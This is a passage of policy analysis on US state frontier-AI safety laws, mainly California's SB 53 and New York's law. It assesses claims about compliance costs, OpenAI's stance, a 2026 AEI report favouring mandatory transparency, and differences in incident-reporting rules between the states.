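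The evidence that SB 53 is expensive to comply with is weak. No developer seems to have published what it spends on compliance, and the law lets companies reuse documents they already produce. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The headline is a little unfair, since OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but never formally opposed SB 53. SB 53 spares smaller companies most of its duties, which makes it less likely that OpenAI supports tougher rules because they would hurt smaller competitors.

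Some free-market advocates accept the laws' basic approach. In *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), John Bailey compared the three states' laws and concluded that mandatory transparency is the right way to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Because he compared how the states regulate, his work supports the laws' design more than it shows that they have made anyone safer.

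The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is also weak so far, because only one of the three laws is fully in force and all three define a critical safety incident the same way. From January, New York will require incident reports sooner than California does, but a developer can meet the shorter deadline in both states. New York's power to add reporting requirements could cause companies more trouble, because they can't prepare for rules the new office hasn't written yet.
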